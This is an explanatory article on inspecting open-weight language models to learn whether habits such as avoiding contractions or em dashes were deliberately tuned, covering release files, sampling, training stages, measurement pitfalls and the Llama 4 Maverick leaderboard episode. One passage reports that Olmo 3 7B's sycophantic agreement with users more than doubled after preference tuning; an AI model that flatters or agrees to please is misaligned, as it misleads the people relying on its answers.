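# Inspecting open-weight language models for deliberate tuning choices

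## What an open-weight release contains and what tuning changes

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights. These billions of numbers, together with the text so far, determine which word is likely to come next. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and look at what it computes along the way. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use such models, treats "open-weight" as the most precise term because it covers any published weights, whatever the licence and however little the developer discloses about training.

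Suppose an open-weight model almost always writes "do not" instead of "don't". The developer may have edited the training answers to make the assistant sound formal, or the habit may be an accident of whose prose went into training. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) counted from about 1,200 to over 30,000 contractions per million words among models of the same generation. An outsider's ability to tell from the published files whether someone chose the habit depends first on which files there are.

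### What is in the files

Developers build a chat model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of web pages, papers and code. This produces a base model, which continues text well but answers questions unreliably. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had to show its base models three worked examples before each question. It ran the test both with and without formatting marks in those examples, because a base model may copy the layout as well as the task. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into a tuned model that acts as an assistant.

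A release may include the products of both phases or only those of the last phase. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is among the most open releases. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes "every stage, checkpoint, data point, and dependency". A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

| Part of a release | What it holds | Typical weights-only release | Olmo 3 |
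|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weights | The finished assistant | Yes | Yes |
| Base weights | The model before post-training | Often | Yes |
| Tokenizer | Rules for cutting text into pieces | Yes | Yes |
| Chat template | Markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's | Usually | Yes |
| Model card | The developer's description of the model | Usually, in varying detail | Yes, with a long technical report |
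| Tuning data | Example answers and pairs of better and worse answers | Rarely | Yes |
| Reward definitions | What reinforcement learning rewarded | Rarely | Prompts and training code |
| Intermediate checkpoints | The weights after each stage | Rarely | Yes |

Even the base weights can be missing from an open-weight release. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba released no base model for Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model, so nobody outside the company can compare its style before and after tuning.

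The chat template is worth checking first because some templates insert a default system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. An instruction to write formally could explain the missing "don't" without any special training.

Developers' omissions are easier to document for pretraining than for tuning. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 releases on 24 disclosure criteria about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, and the 14 open-source ones met 16.07. Part of that gap follows from how the two groups are defined, but no open-weight release met the criteria for replicable data or for access to training code. The audit did not cover tuning data, so it is only indirect evidence about contractions. Models with available training data also make up a shrinking share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence*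 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that their share on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Those figures cover every type of model, including image generators.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) looks for the source of another stock phrase, "rather than", in published preference data that developers used to tune open models. With the weights alone, an outsider can see such a phrase in the output but cannot look up the examples that may have taught the model to use it.

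### From text to a sampled word

Olmo 3 is a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for chat models. Its tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model produces one token at a time. Many tokenizers split "don't" into "don" and "'t", and "do not" into "do" and "not". The two forms therefore often diverge at a single token, where the model produces either "don" or "do".

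The model then looks up each token in a table of weights and gets a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, one operation (attention) mixes in information from earlier tokens and another transforms each vector separately. Both operations mostly multiply vectors by matrices of weights. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. Unlike the weights, activations change with each text.

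After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by one more matrix of weights. This gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for every token, so the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits: p(a)/p(b) = exp(z_a − z_b). Take a made-up case in which, after the word "I", the token "do" has a logit of 5 and "don" has a logit of 2. The odds are then e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, in favour of "do". (Some of those cases will go on to "I do like" and have nothing to do with negation, which is one reason why a single pair of logits is a rough guide to the habit.)

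The program that runs the model draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Users can make likely tokens even likelier by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, a difference of 3 between two logits becomes 6, and the odds rise from about 20 to 1 to about 400 to 1. A token that the weights only moderately disfavor may therefore almost never appear in the output.

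No parameter in this chain is labeled "contractions". The logit for "don" is a sum of thousands of products, each involving an activation that depends on earlier layers, and the same weights are also used to produce every other word the model can write. Changes to the weights are no easier to interpret. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that the differences left by tuning "are not generally interpretable". An investigator therefore has to compare related models, or change the prompt, activations or weights and count contractions again.

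### What each stage of tuning does

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with finished answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. For a prompt x and an answer y, Goel and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised as

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the answer's token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. The formula makes no distinction between content and manner. If the example answers write "do not" where the base model would have written "don't", training shifts probability from "don" to "do" in such places.

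For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.15 million prompts at this stage and replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. The new answers follow GPT-4.1's habits with contractions. Some of the older answers may have stayed, since *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists all three models as sources of the data. Developers also edit wording on purpose. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, describes pipelines that remove common phrases such as "Certainly" from training data, and a filter for "don't" would work the same way.

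Preference tuning starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The most common method in open releases is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected answers, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training reacts. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so training responds to differences between the two. If the chosen answers use fewer contractions, the model will tend to learn to use fewer, but if both use them equally often, training will have little effect on how often the model uses them.

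Many of the roughly 260,000 pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct contrast an answer from the large model Qwen3 32B with one from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B. The pairs were meant to teach quality, but any other consistent difference between the two models also becomes part of the training signal. Ettinger and colleagues found that larger models write longer answers and that models tuned on the pairs became wordy, so they limited the gap in length to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data. That filter acts only on length, so it would not remove a difference in contraction use. The pairs may also have passed on a character trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with the user more than doubled after DPO, and that the Qwen pairs alone produced a higher rate than pairs judged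 by a GPT model.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. The rewards for Olmo 3 come partly from programs that check a mathematical result, run code against tests or verify that an answer obeys an explicit instruction, and partly from a language model that judges open-ended chat. The algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt and drops any prompt on which they all score the same. Training therefore directly encourages or discourages contractions only where their use correlates with reward among answers to the same prompt. A judge model that scores "do not" as more polished would create that correlation. An arithmetic checker would not reward either form, but contraction use can still drift if the correct answers happen to be formal.

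Another tuning choice, which checkpoint to use, leaves no trace in any dataset. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better on a "vibe test", an informal reading of the model's answers. They picked the final checkpoint by scores, answer length and another vibe test. A reader who dislikes stiff prose could influence such a choice even if no one had written a rule about contractions.

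### Habit, stage and intention

The claim that a developer "tuned the model to avoid contractions" contains three questions, and each needs its own evidence.

**Is the habit in the weights?** The tuned weights alone are enough to test this. The habit could instead come from a system prompt, the sampling settings, the kind of question asked or the template around it, but an outsider can vary all of these. They affect the result a good deal. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far replies follow a user's informal style, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do. The base version of OLMo 2 7B scores 0.413 under the chat template. The same weights score 0.023 in the paper's table across models, apparently with the request framed differently.

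Identifying which training stage introduced a behavior requires at least the base model, and preferably a checkpoint after every stage. It also requires checking the order of the stages. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct started from the fine-tuned "Think" model, which was trained to reason at length, so comparing Instruct with the base model covers two rounds of fine-tuning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked quirks that Tülu 3, another model family with public checkpoints, had picked up in supervised fine-tuning. Later training strengthened some and weakened others with no clear pattern, but in general did not remove them. A low contraction rate in a finished model may therefore be the combined result of changes at several stages.

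The weights are least informative about whether anyone intended a habit, because a written rule against "don't", a switch to GPT-4.1's answers and a contrast between two Qwen models could all produce the same one. Rudnicka and Juzek list training data, raters' preferences and system prompts among the possible causes of the differences they measured, but do not test these causes. Evidence of intention has to come mostly from what developers write down. Lambert values published model specifications, which state how a model should behave, because they help outsiders tell intended behaviour from side effects of training. He adds that the public literature has largely left the deliberate shaping of character unexplored. Outsiders can read about the original bias in the length of Olmo 3's answers, the filter and the team's reason for using it in one report. They will usually have only the habit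 itself to start from when they study a missing "don't" in a weights-only release.

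## Measuring a stylistic habit and checking that it lies in the weights

An outsider who suspects that a model avoids "don't" has to start by counting how often the model uses it, and small counting errors can hide a real habit or suggest one that doesn't exist. Rudnicka and Juzek gave every model in their study the same essay prompts and counted the contractions in the answers.

### Counting contractions

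The prompts come from a 2024 collection by Improta and colleagues and ask for essays on climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation. Rudnicka and Juzek reused the texts Improta's team had generated with six models and added six newer models, with about 1,000 texts per topic from each. They set the temperature to 0.5 and top-p to 0.95, so the program sampled only from the smallest set of tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Every new model received the same system prompt, which asked for an appropriate response and did not mention style.

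They counted contractions only in the essays on health misinformation. Their script searches for 35 forms in six groups: fifteen negations such as "don't" and "can't", six forms with "'s" such as "it's", and smaller groups for "'m", "'re", "'ve" and "'d". It matches only whole listed forms, so it does not count possessives such as "the doctor's". The list has no forms with "'ll", so the totals are slightly too low for any model that uses them.

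The first version of the search missed many contractions. When the researchers checked the results by hand, they found that the models used eight different characters as apostrophes, including the curly apostrophe, two accents and the prime sign. A script that matches only the straight apostrophe would give a contraction rate near zero for a model that writes "don’t" with a curly one, and an investigator could easily mistake that for deliberate tuning. The final script matches all eight characters.

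| Model | Open-weight | Contractions per million words | Negations only ("don't", "can't" etc.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 30,612 | 14,549 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | Yes | 7,505 | 932 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Yes | 4,908 | 1,048 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 2,260 | 226 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | No | 1,236 | 723 |
| GPT-3.5 (2024 texts) | No | 120 | 13 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 used a contraction about every 33 words. GPT-3.5 used 36 in roughly 300,000 words.

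Ranking models by total contractions can give the wrong order for contracted negations like "don't". Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from the 2024 collection, has 5,502 contractions per million, but only 80 of those are negations, and nearly all the rest are forms like "it's". GPT-5.4 Mini has less than a quarter as many contractions in total but about nine times as many contracted negations.

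A rate per million words also depends on how often a model has occasion to use a negative at all. On average, the newer models wrote 3,139 contracted negations per million words and the 2024 models 97. Without Claude Haiku 4.5 the newer average falls to 857, which is still almost nine times the older one. But in a separate analysis of common words, Rudnicka and Juzek found that "not" itself was among the words most typical of the newer models. Some of the increase may therefore come from essays that deny more things. A better measure would be the share of opportunities in which the model contracts:

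share = c / (c + f)

Here c is the number of contracted forms and f is the number of full forms, such as "do not", that the model could have contracted. The study counts only c. Its figures show large differences in how the essays read, but they do not measure what share of the time a model chose "don't" over "do not".

### How much the same model varies

Besides using Improta's texts from Mistral-7B, Rudnicka and Juzek ran the model twice more on the same prompts as a check on noise, with the known settings copied and new random seeds. Improta's texts contain 2,956 contractions per million words, and the reruns contain 3,631 and 3,688. The rate was 23 to 25% higher in the reruns, although nobody had retuned the model.

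Random sampling probably explains little of this, because the two reruns differ by less than 2%. Something in the set-up must have changed between 2024 and 2026. The researchers saw a similar shift in their analysis of common words and suggest that it came from both random variation and changes in LM Studio, the desktop program that ran the model. They also left several settings at their defaults, including the repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

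One model on one topic is a weak basis for an error margin, but it is a reason to disregard small gaps. OLMo-3-7B's rate is 8% above that of Llama 3 8B (4,536), and GPT-5.4 Mini's is 14% above that of GPT-4o (1,085). A software update could produce either gap, but it could not plausibly produce the fourfold gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-Nemo.

Rudnicka and Juzek's claims about causes go beyond their data. They call each model's style an idiolect, the linguist's term for one person's habits of expression, and define an idiolect as something that emerges from a history of language use and is not chosen. They also describe the models' styles as unintentional and impossible to remove by prompting. Their counts support the claim that the styles are consistent and differ between models. But the study used a single system prompt, so it did not test whether another prompt would remove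 a habit, and it provides no evidence about what the developers wanted. The researchers suggest that the shift between generations occurred because several companies may buy training text from the same suppliers, but they offer this explanation only as plausible.

### Whole styles are stable enough to identify a model

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's overall style is consistent enough to identify the model. They collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, trained a classifier to name the source using 10,000 answers per model, and tested it on the rest. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy was 96.3% in distinguishing four small open-weight tuned models.

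For the open-weight models, the result also held when the prompts changed. Classifiers trained on answers to one collection of prompts scored at least 88% on answers to three others. Accuracy fell only to 93.0% when the researchers asked for at most 100 words in one paragraph, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting.

To find out where the signal lies, they altered the answers of the five assistants and trained new classifiers on the altered text.

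| What the classifier read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% |

Much of the signal is in word choice, since shuffling the words lowers the classifier's accuracy only modestly. A simple statistical model that uses only single words and word pairs still reaches 85.5%, helped by phrases such as "certainly" for ChatGPT and "according to" for Claude. But the classifier also works on Chinese translations, which have no English words or contractions, so there it must rely on which points an answer makes, in what order and in how much detail. The classifier's accuracy is therefore strong evidence that models have stable styles but weak evidence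 about any single habit, because a model could start writing "don't" and remain just as easy to recognise.

Styles are also harder to detect when a model has less freedom. In *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of academic writing, models from four families polished abstracts. The paper reports about 60% accuracy in telling the four apart and 80 to 90% for pairs. The classifiers differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but polishing keeps much of someone else's wording. Free writing is therefore the better test for a count of contractions.

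Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama 3.1 and another on answers from Gemma 2. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. Fine-tuning two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on example answers can evidently put a style into the weights, and using the same examples can make two different models sound alike.

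### Separating the weights from the prompt

None of this shows where a particular habit in a given product comes from. On a website, the output depends on both the weights and whatever the provider has added around them, but an investigator who runs the model files locally can change one thing at a time.

The system prompt is the easiest part to check. Printing the text that the chat template produces reveals any default instructions. The investigator can then count contractions with those instructions, with none, and with a neutral sentence in their place. If contractions stay rare in all three cases, the default instructions are not the cause. Asking for casual prose also shows how firm the habit is, since a model may avoid contractions by default but use them freely on request.

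The position of the instructions may matter too. Rudnicka and Juzek put their system prompt in the system role for the closed models but at the start of the user's message for the open ones, so their comparison mixes a difference in weights with a difference in placement. Anyone can rerun the open models with the prompt in the other position. API users can also move the prompt for the closed models, but they cannot see what else the provider adds.

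The template itself needs a different test, because its markers contain no instruction about style and can still change it. *As a Language Model* (2026) studies statements such as "I'm just a language model" in eight open models, and compares base weights with plain text, tuned weights with plain text, and tuned weights with the chat template. If R is the rate of a habit, the whole difference between the base model and the finished assistant splits into two parts:

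R(tuned, template) − R(base, plain) = [R(tuned, template) − R(tuned, plain)] + [R(tuned, plain) − R(base, plain)]

Only the template changes in the first bracket, and only the weights change in the second. The template had a marked effect on these statements. The paper describes it as a switch between a voice that disclaims inner experience and one that speaks as if it had some.

The split leaves out the base model inside the chat template, so it cannot show whether the template would have had the same effect before tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes that test by running every checkpoint both in plain text and in the template. It measures how firm a model's answers are as a lead in logits. The tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, and Tülu 3, were about equally firm in both formats, with each model's two leads differing by at most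 1.4 logits. Mistral's lead rose from between 5 and 8 logits in plain text to between 14 and 16 in the template, and Qwen2.5's rose by less. No tuned model lost the behaviour without the template. The size of the template's effect thus varies by model, so a result for Llama can't be assumed to hold for Mistral.

A habit that weakens without the template may still lie in the weights. Post-training usually shows a model thousands of answers inside the same template markers, which can train the weights to produce a certain style whenever those markers appear. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that models asked for a metaphor about time inside their templates mostly described it as a river or a weaver. Without the templates, the same weights also produced mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. For contractions, the fairest baseline is the template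 with no system prompt, because the developer tuned the model in that format. A run without the template then shows whether the habit extends beyond the assistant's role.

A low temperature exaggerates a habit, and top-p can remove a rare form entirely. Suppose a model gives "don't" a probability of one in six and "do not" five in six, ignoring all other words. At a temperature of 0.5, "don't" falls to just under 4%. If the program then applies a top-p of 0.95, "do not" alone covers more than 95%, so the program never writes "don't". Programs differ in whether they apply temperature before or after top-p, so the same settings can produce different text in different software. A temperature of 1 with no top-p cutoff is better for measuring a preference because it samples from the model's own probabilities.

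This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that sampling settings are hard to infer from the text. Their classifier identified which of five temperatures had produced a Llama 3.1 8B answer with only 37.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 20%. But it classified one answer at a time by its whole style, and a count over half a million words can detect much smaller shifts.

A thorough test would also cover several topics and stylistic features. If contractions fall while everything else stays informal, the cause is probably narrower than a general shift towards formal prose. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compares 16 models under various prompts and settings, using the linguist Douglas Biber's method, which combines counts of many grammatical features into a few dimensions of style.

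### Llama 4 Maverick: the wrong weights

All these controls assume that the text under study came from the published files. In April 2025 many people wrongly assumed this about Llama 4 Maverick.

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. Users soon noticed that the model they had downloaded behaved very differently from the one on the leaderboard, even with the system prompt Meta recommended. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter article, cited the phrase in the announcement and concluded that the leaderboard model was a different one, which Meta had not released.

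LMArena confirmed this a few days later in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Meta had entered the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers in them as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, the entry dropped from second to fifth. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

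Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge the variant was a chat-optimised version, one of many it experiments with. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven quality users saw to services that had not yet set the model up properly. That may be true of some services, but it does not explain the gap between what users saw and the leaderboard result, because Meta's own announcement shows that it used a separate version there.

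The version of Maverick on the leaderboard used emoticons heavily and consistently. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that users missed this style in the released model. Running the downloaded files on the same prompts would have exposed the mismatch, but not how Meta made the leaderboard variant, because outsiders never had its weights to compare.

Maverick's variant was one of many Meta models tested on LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 43 private Meta models on the site's text and vision leaderboards. The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will publish. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Developers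 may still test several anonymous variants before release. They may also choose the system prompt for a public model, so a habit that appears in answers from the right weights could still come from the prompt.

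## Comparing checkpoints to find the training stage

Once an investigator knows that a habit lies in the weights, the next question is which part of training put it there. The simplest test is to run the base model and the tuned model on the same input, count the habit in both outputs and attribute the difference to post-training. If the developer has also published checkpoints from between the stages, the investigator can repeat the count for each one. With R for the rate of the habit, the total change splits into steps:

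R(final) − R(base) = [R(SFT) − R(base)] + [R(DPO) − R(SFT)] + [R(final) − R(DPO)]

The two sides of the equation are always equal, but a bracket measures the effect of a stage only if nothing else differs between the two runs. This condition is hardest to meet for the first bracket, which compares a base model with an assistant, because the two treat the same input differently.

### Giving both versions the same text to continue

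A base model continues text, so the fairest way to compare it with its tuned version is to have both continue the same passage. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took 12,000 English texts from six genres and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3, in two sizes, and to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They asked each model for 500 more words in the same style. The second passage serves as a human counterpart to each model's text, on the same subject and in the same genre.

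Reinhart and colleagues then counted 66 features from Biber's list. The tuned models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances") at two to five times the human rate, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction", at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to the human rates. One type of classifier distinguished human text from a tuned model's text with at least 93% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 75% for the base models. The researchers conclude that the style comes from tuning and not only from the choice of pretraining text.

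Contractions are also on Biber's list. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reproduces his table of weights, where contractions have a weight of 0.90, one of the highest on the dimension that runs from conversational to information-heavy prose. In human writing, denser prose usually has fewer contractions. A drop after tuning is therefore plausible for Llama 3, but a model can use many nouns and still write "don't", so contractions need their own count. The study's main text focuses on the markers of dense prose, and a supplement lists the rates for all 66 features.

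Milička and colleagues used almost the same design on British texts. They scored each text on Biber's six dimensions and divided a model's average drift by a measure of how much human texts vary from one half to the next:

b = mean(v_human − v_model) / SE(v_second half − v_first half)

Here v is a text's score on one dimension and SE is the standard error. The correction matters because human authors also drift. On the conversational dimension, the second halves of the human texts scored 1.5 points lower on average than the first halves. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human continuations, and its overall drift was about the same as the difference between two halves of a human text. Most models moved towards information-heavy prose.

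### What else differs between a base model and an assistant

Even a continuation task does not give both versions quite the same input. The tuned models in Milička's study tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve and would summarise or rate it, so the researchers added a system prompt telling them to continue in the same style. The base models got only the passage. Prompts can change style a good deal. When the team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo ChatGPT's long default system prompt, its style moved closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under the short prompt.

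The alternative is to ask both versions a question, adding worked examples before it for the base model, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did. That paper uses the base model only as a reference point and bases its conclusions on the later checkpoints. The examples would be a serious problem for a contraction count, since a base model shown three answers full of "do not" will probably write "do not" too.

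Base and tuned versions also produce different errors that can distort word counts. Llama 3's base models tend to repeat themselves, and Reinhart and colleagues found one text in which the 8B model wrote the name "Deborah" 308 times. The tuned versions sometimes opened with "Here is the continuation of the text", which raised their count for "continuation". Some models refused or gave unusable answers, and removing those cases left the researchers with 8,290 of the 12,000 texts. A single looping sentence containing "don't" could similarly distort a contraction rate, so an investigator should also check how many separate texts show the habit.

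The genre of the test texts can hide or exaggerate a change. Milička's team compared GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, which is not a true base model, with its chat version. Fiction changed most, while press and academic texts hardly changed. A test on news articles alone might therefore miss a loss of contractions that is obvious in dialogue.

A base model may already have learned from assistants, because web pages now contain a lot of text written by chat models. Milička and colleagues say they cannot rule out such text in the training data of newer base models like Llama and Mistral. If a base model has picked up an assistant's habits this way, subtracting its rate from the tuned model's rate understates what tuning can do. The team's cleanest comparison uses davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model. But when an old base model is compared with a new tuned one, a difference could come from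 tuning or from anything else that changed between the two generations. This problem affects *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, which finds that newer tuned models use a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than older untuned ones.

### The em dash in Llama 3.1

Readers associate the em dash with AI writing more often than any other punctuation mark. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve tuned models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, once with no instructions about format and once with instructions to write plain prose without headings, lists or bold text. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models.

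| Model | Open-weight | No format instruction | Plain prose requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Yes | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | No | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (three topics) | No | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12, so several of these models are well within the human range. In another run, Freeburg told four models not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped completely, but GPT-4.1 still wrote 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 wrote 1.57. Length also affects the rate. In three 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1's rate without instructions rose to 14.03.

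Freeburg argues that models learn to use dashes as dividers from Markdown, the plain-text formatting common on GitHub and Reddit, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency, partly through annotators' preferences. The differences between companies' models fit this account, but the companies also used different pretraining data. Only a comparison with the base model can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, and Freeburg tested one such pair, the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model wrote 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the tuned model wrote none. Freeburg takes this to confirm that the tendency exists before tuning and that Meta's post-training removed it.

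The rate of 0.49 stands for four em dashes in 8,186 words, against none in the tuned model's 9,241. Suppose the two versions really used em dashes equally often. Each dash would then fall in the base model's text with a probability equal to that text's share of all the words, and the probability that all four do so is

(8,186 / 17,427)⁴ ≈ 0.05

That is borderline at best. Freeburg's theory also led him to expect that tuning would add dashes, so a fair test should count a difference in either direction. The probability that all four dashes appear in the same model's text, no matter which model, is about 0.13.

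The calculation also assumes that the dashes are independent, but em dashes often come in pairs around an aside. If the four were two pairs, the first probability rises from 0.05 to 0.22, and if they all came from one essay, it rises to 0.47. With only ten essays from the base model, such clustering could easily explain the result.

The tuned model's count of zero is better supported than the difference between the two models. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B also wrote no em dashes in about 10,000 words written without format instructions in the main experiment. If both models used dashes at the same rate, adding those words lowers the probability that all four would fall in the base model's text to about 0.008 if the dashes are independent, but only to about 0.09 if they count as two pairs. The extra essays also came from a different set-up. The base model's rate is uncertain, since four dashes in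 8,186 words are compatible with anything from about 0.13 to 1.25 per 1,000 words.

The study has other limitations. Freeburg worked alone and ran both versions of Llama compressed in the same way, to roughly four bits per weight, but nobody has checked whether the compression affects them equally. The paper also does not explain how he got the base model to write essays. The base model's output had 28 Markdown features and the tuned model's had 5, which suggests that the two were writing different kinds of document. A few dashes in a base model's output are not evidence for the Markdown theory in particular, because a model trained on human prose will write some anyway.

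A pair in which tuning appears to add em dashes would be a better test. Freeburg says the base weights for such a pair are not public, but DeepSeek has published a base version of V3. Comparing Tülu 3 8B with Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B would take less compute. Both started from the same base model, so any difference in their use of dashes must come from post-training.

### Do base models already have the style?

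Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes that tuning does not cause the style associated with AI, the opposite of what Reinhart's team concluded. The study covers 13 models, although its abstract mentions 17, and 24 features, including headings, semicolons and stock phrases like "delve into" but no contractions. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to 15 essay prompts, and Mahapatra divided the rate of each feature by its rate in a large collection of human text. In all five base models, at least 15 of the 24 features differed from the human rate by more than 10%. The tuned models did not differ significantly from their base versions.

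| Pair | Base: average ratio to human text | Tuned: average ratio to human text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

Three of the four averages rose after tuning, by a factor of between two and thirteen. If a thirteenfold rise is not statistically significant, the test is too noisy to show that tuning has no effect. Most of the noise comes from averaging ratios. The tuned OLMo 2 model used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human text did, and headings alone account for more than 80% of its average. Mahapatra compared OLMo with Dolma, a collection with almost no headings, but compared most other models with the Pile, where headings are about 800 times as common. Against the Pile, the same OLMo answers would have a heading ratio of about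 2.6. The Mistral comparison is also flawed because it pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

The two sides also use different human texts as baselines. Reinhart and Milička compare each continuation with the passage the same author wrote next, which keeps the genre fixed. Mahapatra compares the models' essays with a mixture of web pages, code and papers. A person answering those 15 prompts would probably also write "in conclusion" more often than it appears on the average web page, so a base model can deviate from the mixture without having an assistant's style. Mahapatra gives this shift in context as the main explanation for the deviations.

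However, his results suggest that a base model may not be a clean starting point. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" at 178 times the human rate, the highest rate in the study. Text written by AI assistants in the pretraining data could explain this, as could a few answers that got stuck repeating the phrase.

For grammatical habits like contractions, the matched continuations are the stronger evidence. They suggest that the habits come from post-training in Llama 3 and 3.1, the only recent models for which either team compared true base and tuned versions. But continuations test how a model imitates someone else's writing. A tuned model that copies an informal author's "don't" may still avoid it when answering a question, so how often a habit appears in ordinary use has to be measured separately.

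### One stage at a time

Several developers publish checkpoints from individual training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the public stages for OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, a Swiss model. OLMo 2 went through preference tuning (DPO) before reinforcement learning, while Apertus went through reinforcement learning first. If a habit appeared at the DPO stage in both models, it would be hard to attribute to that stage's position in the sequence.

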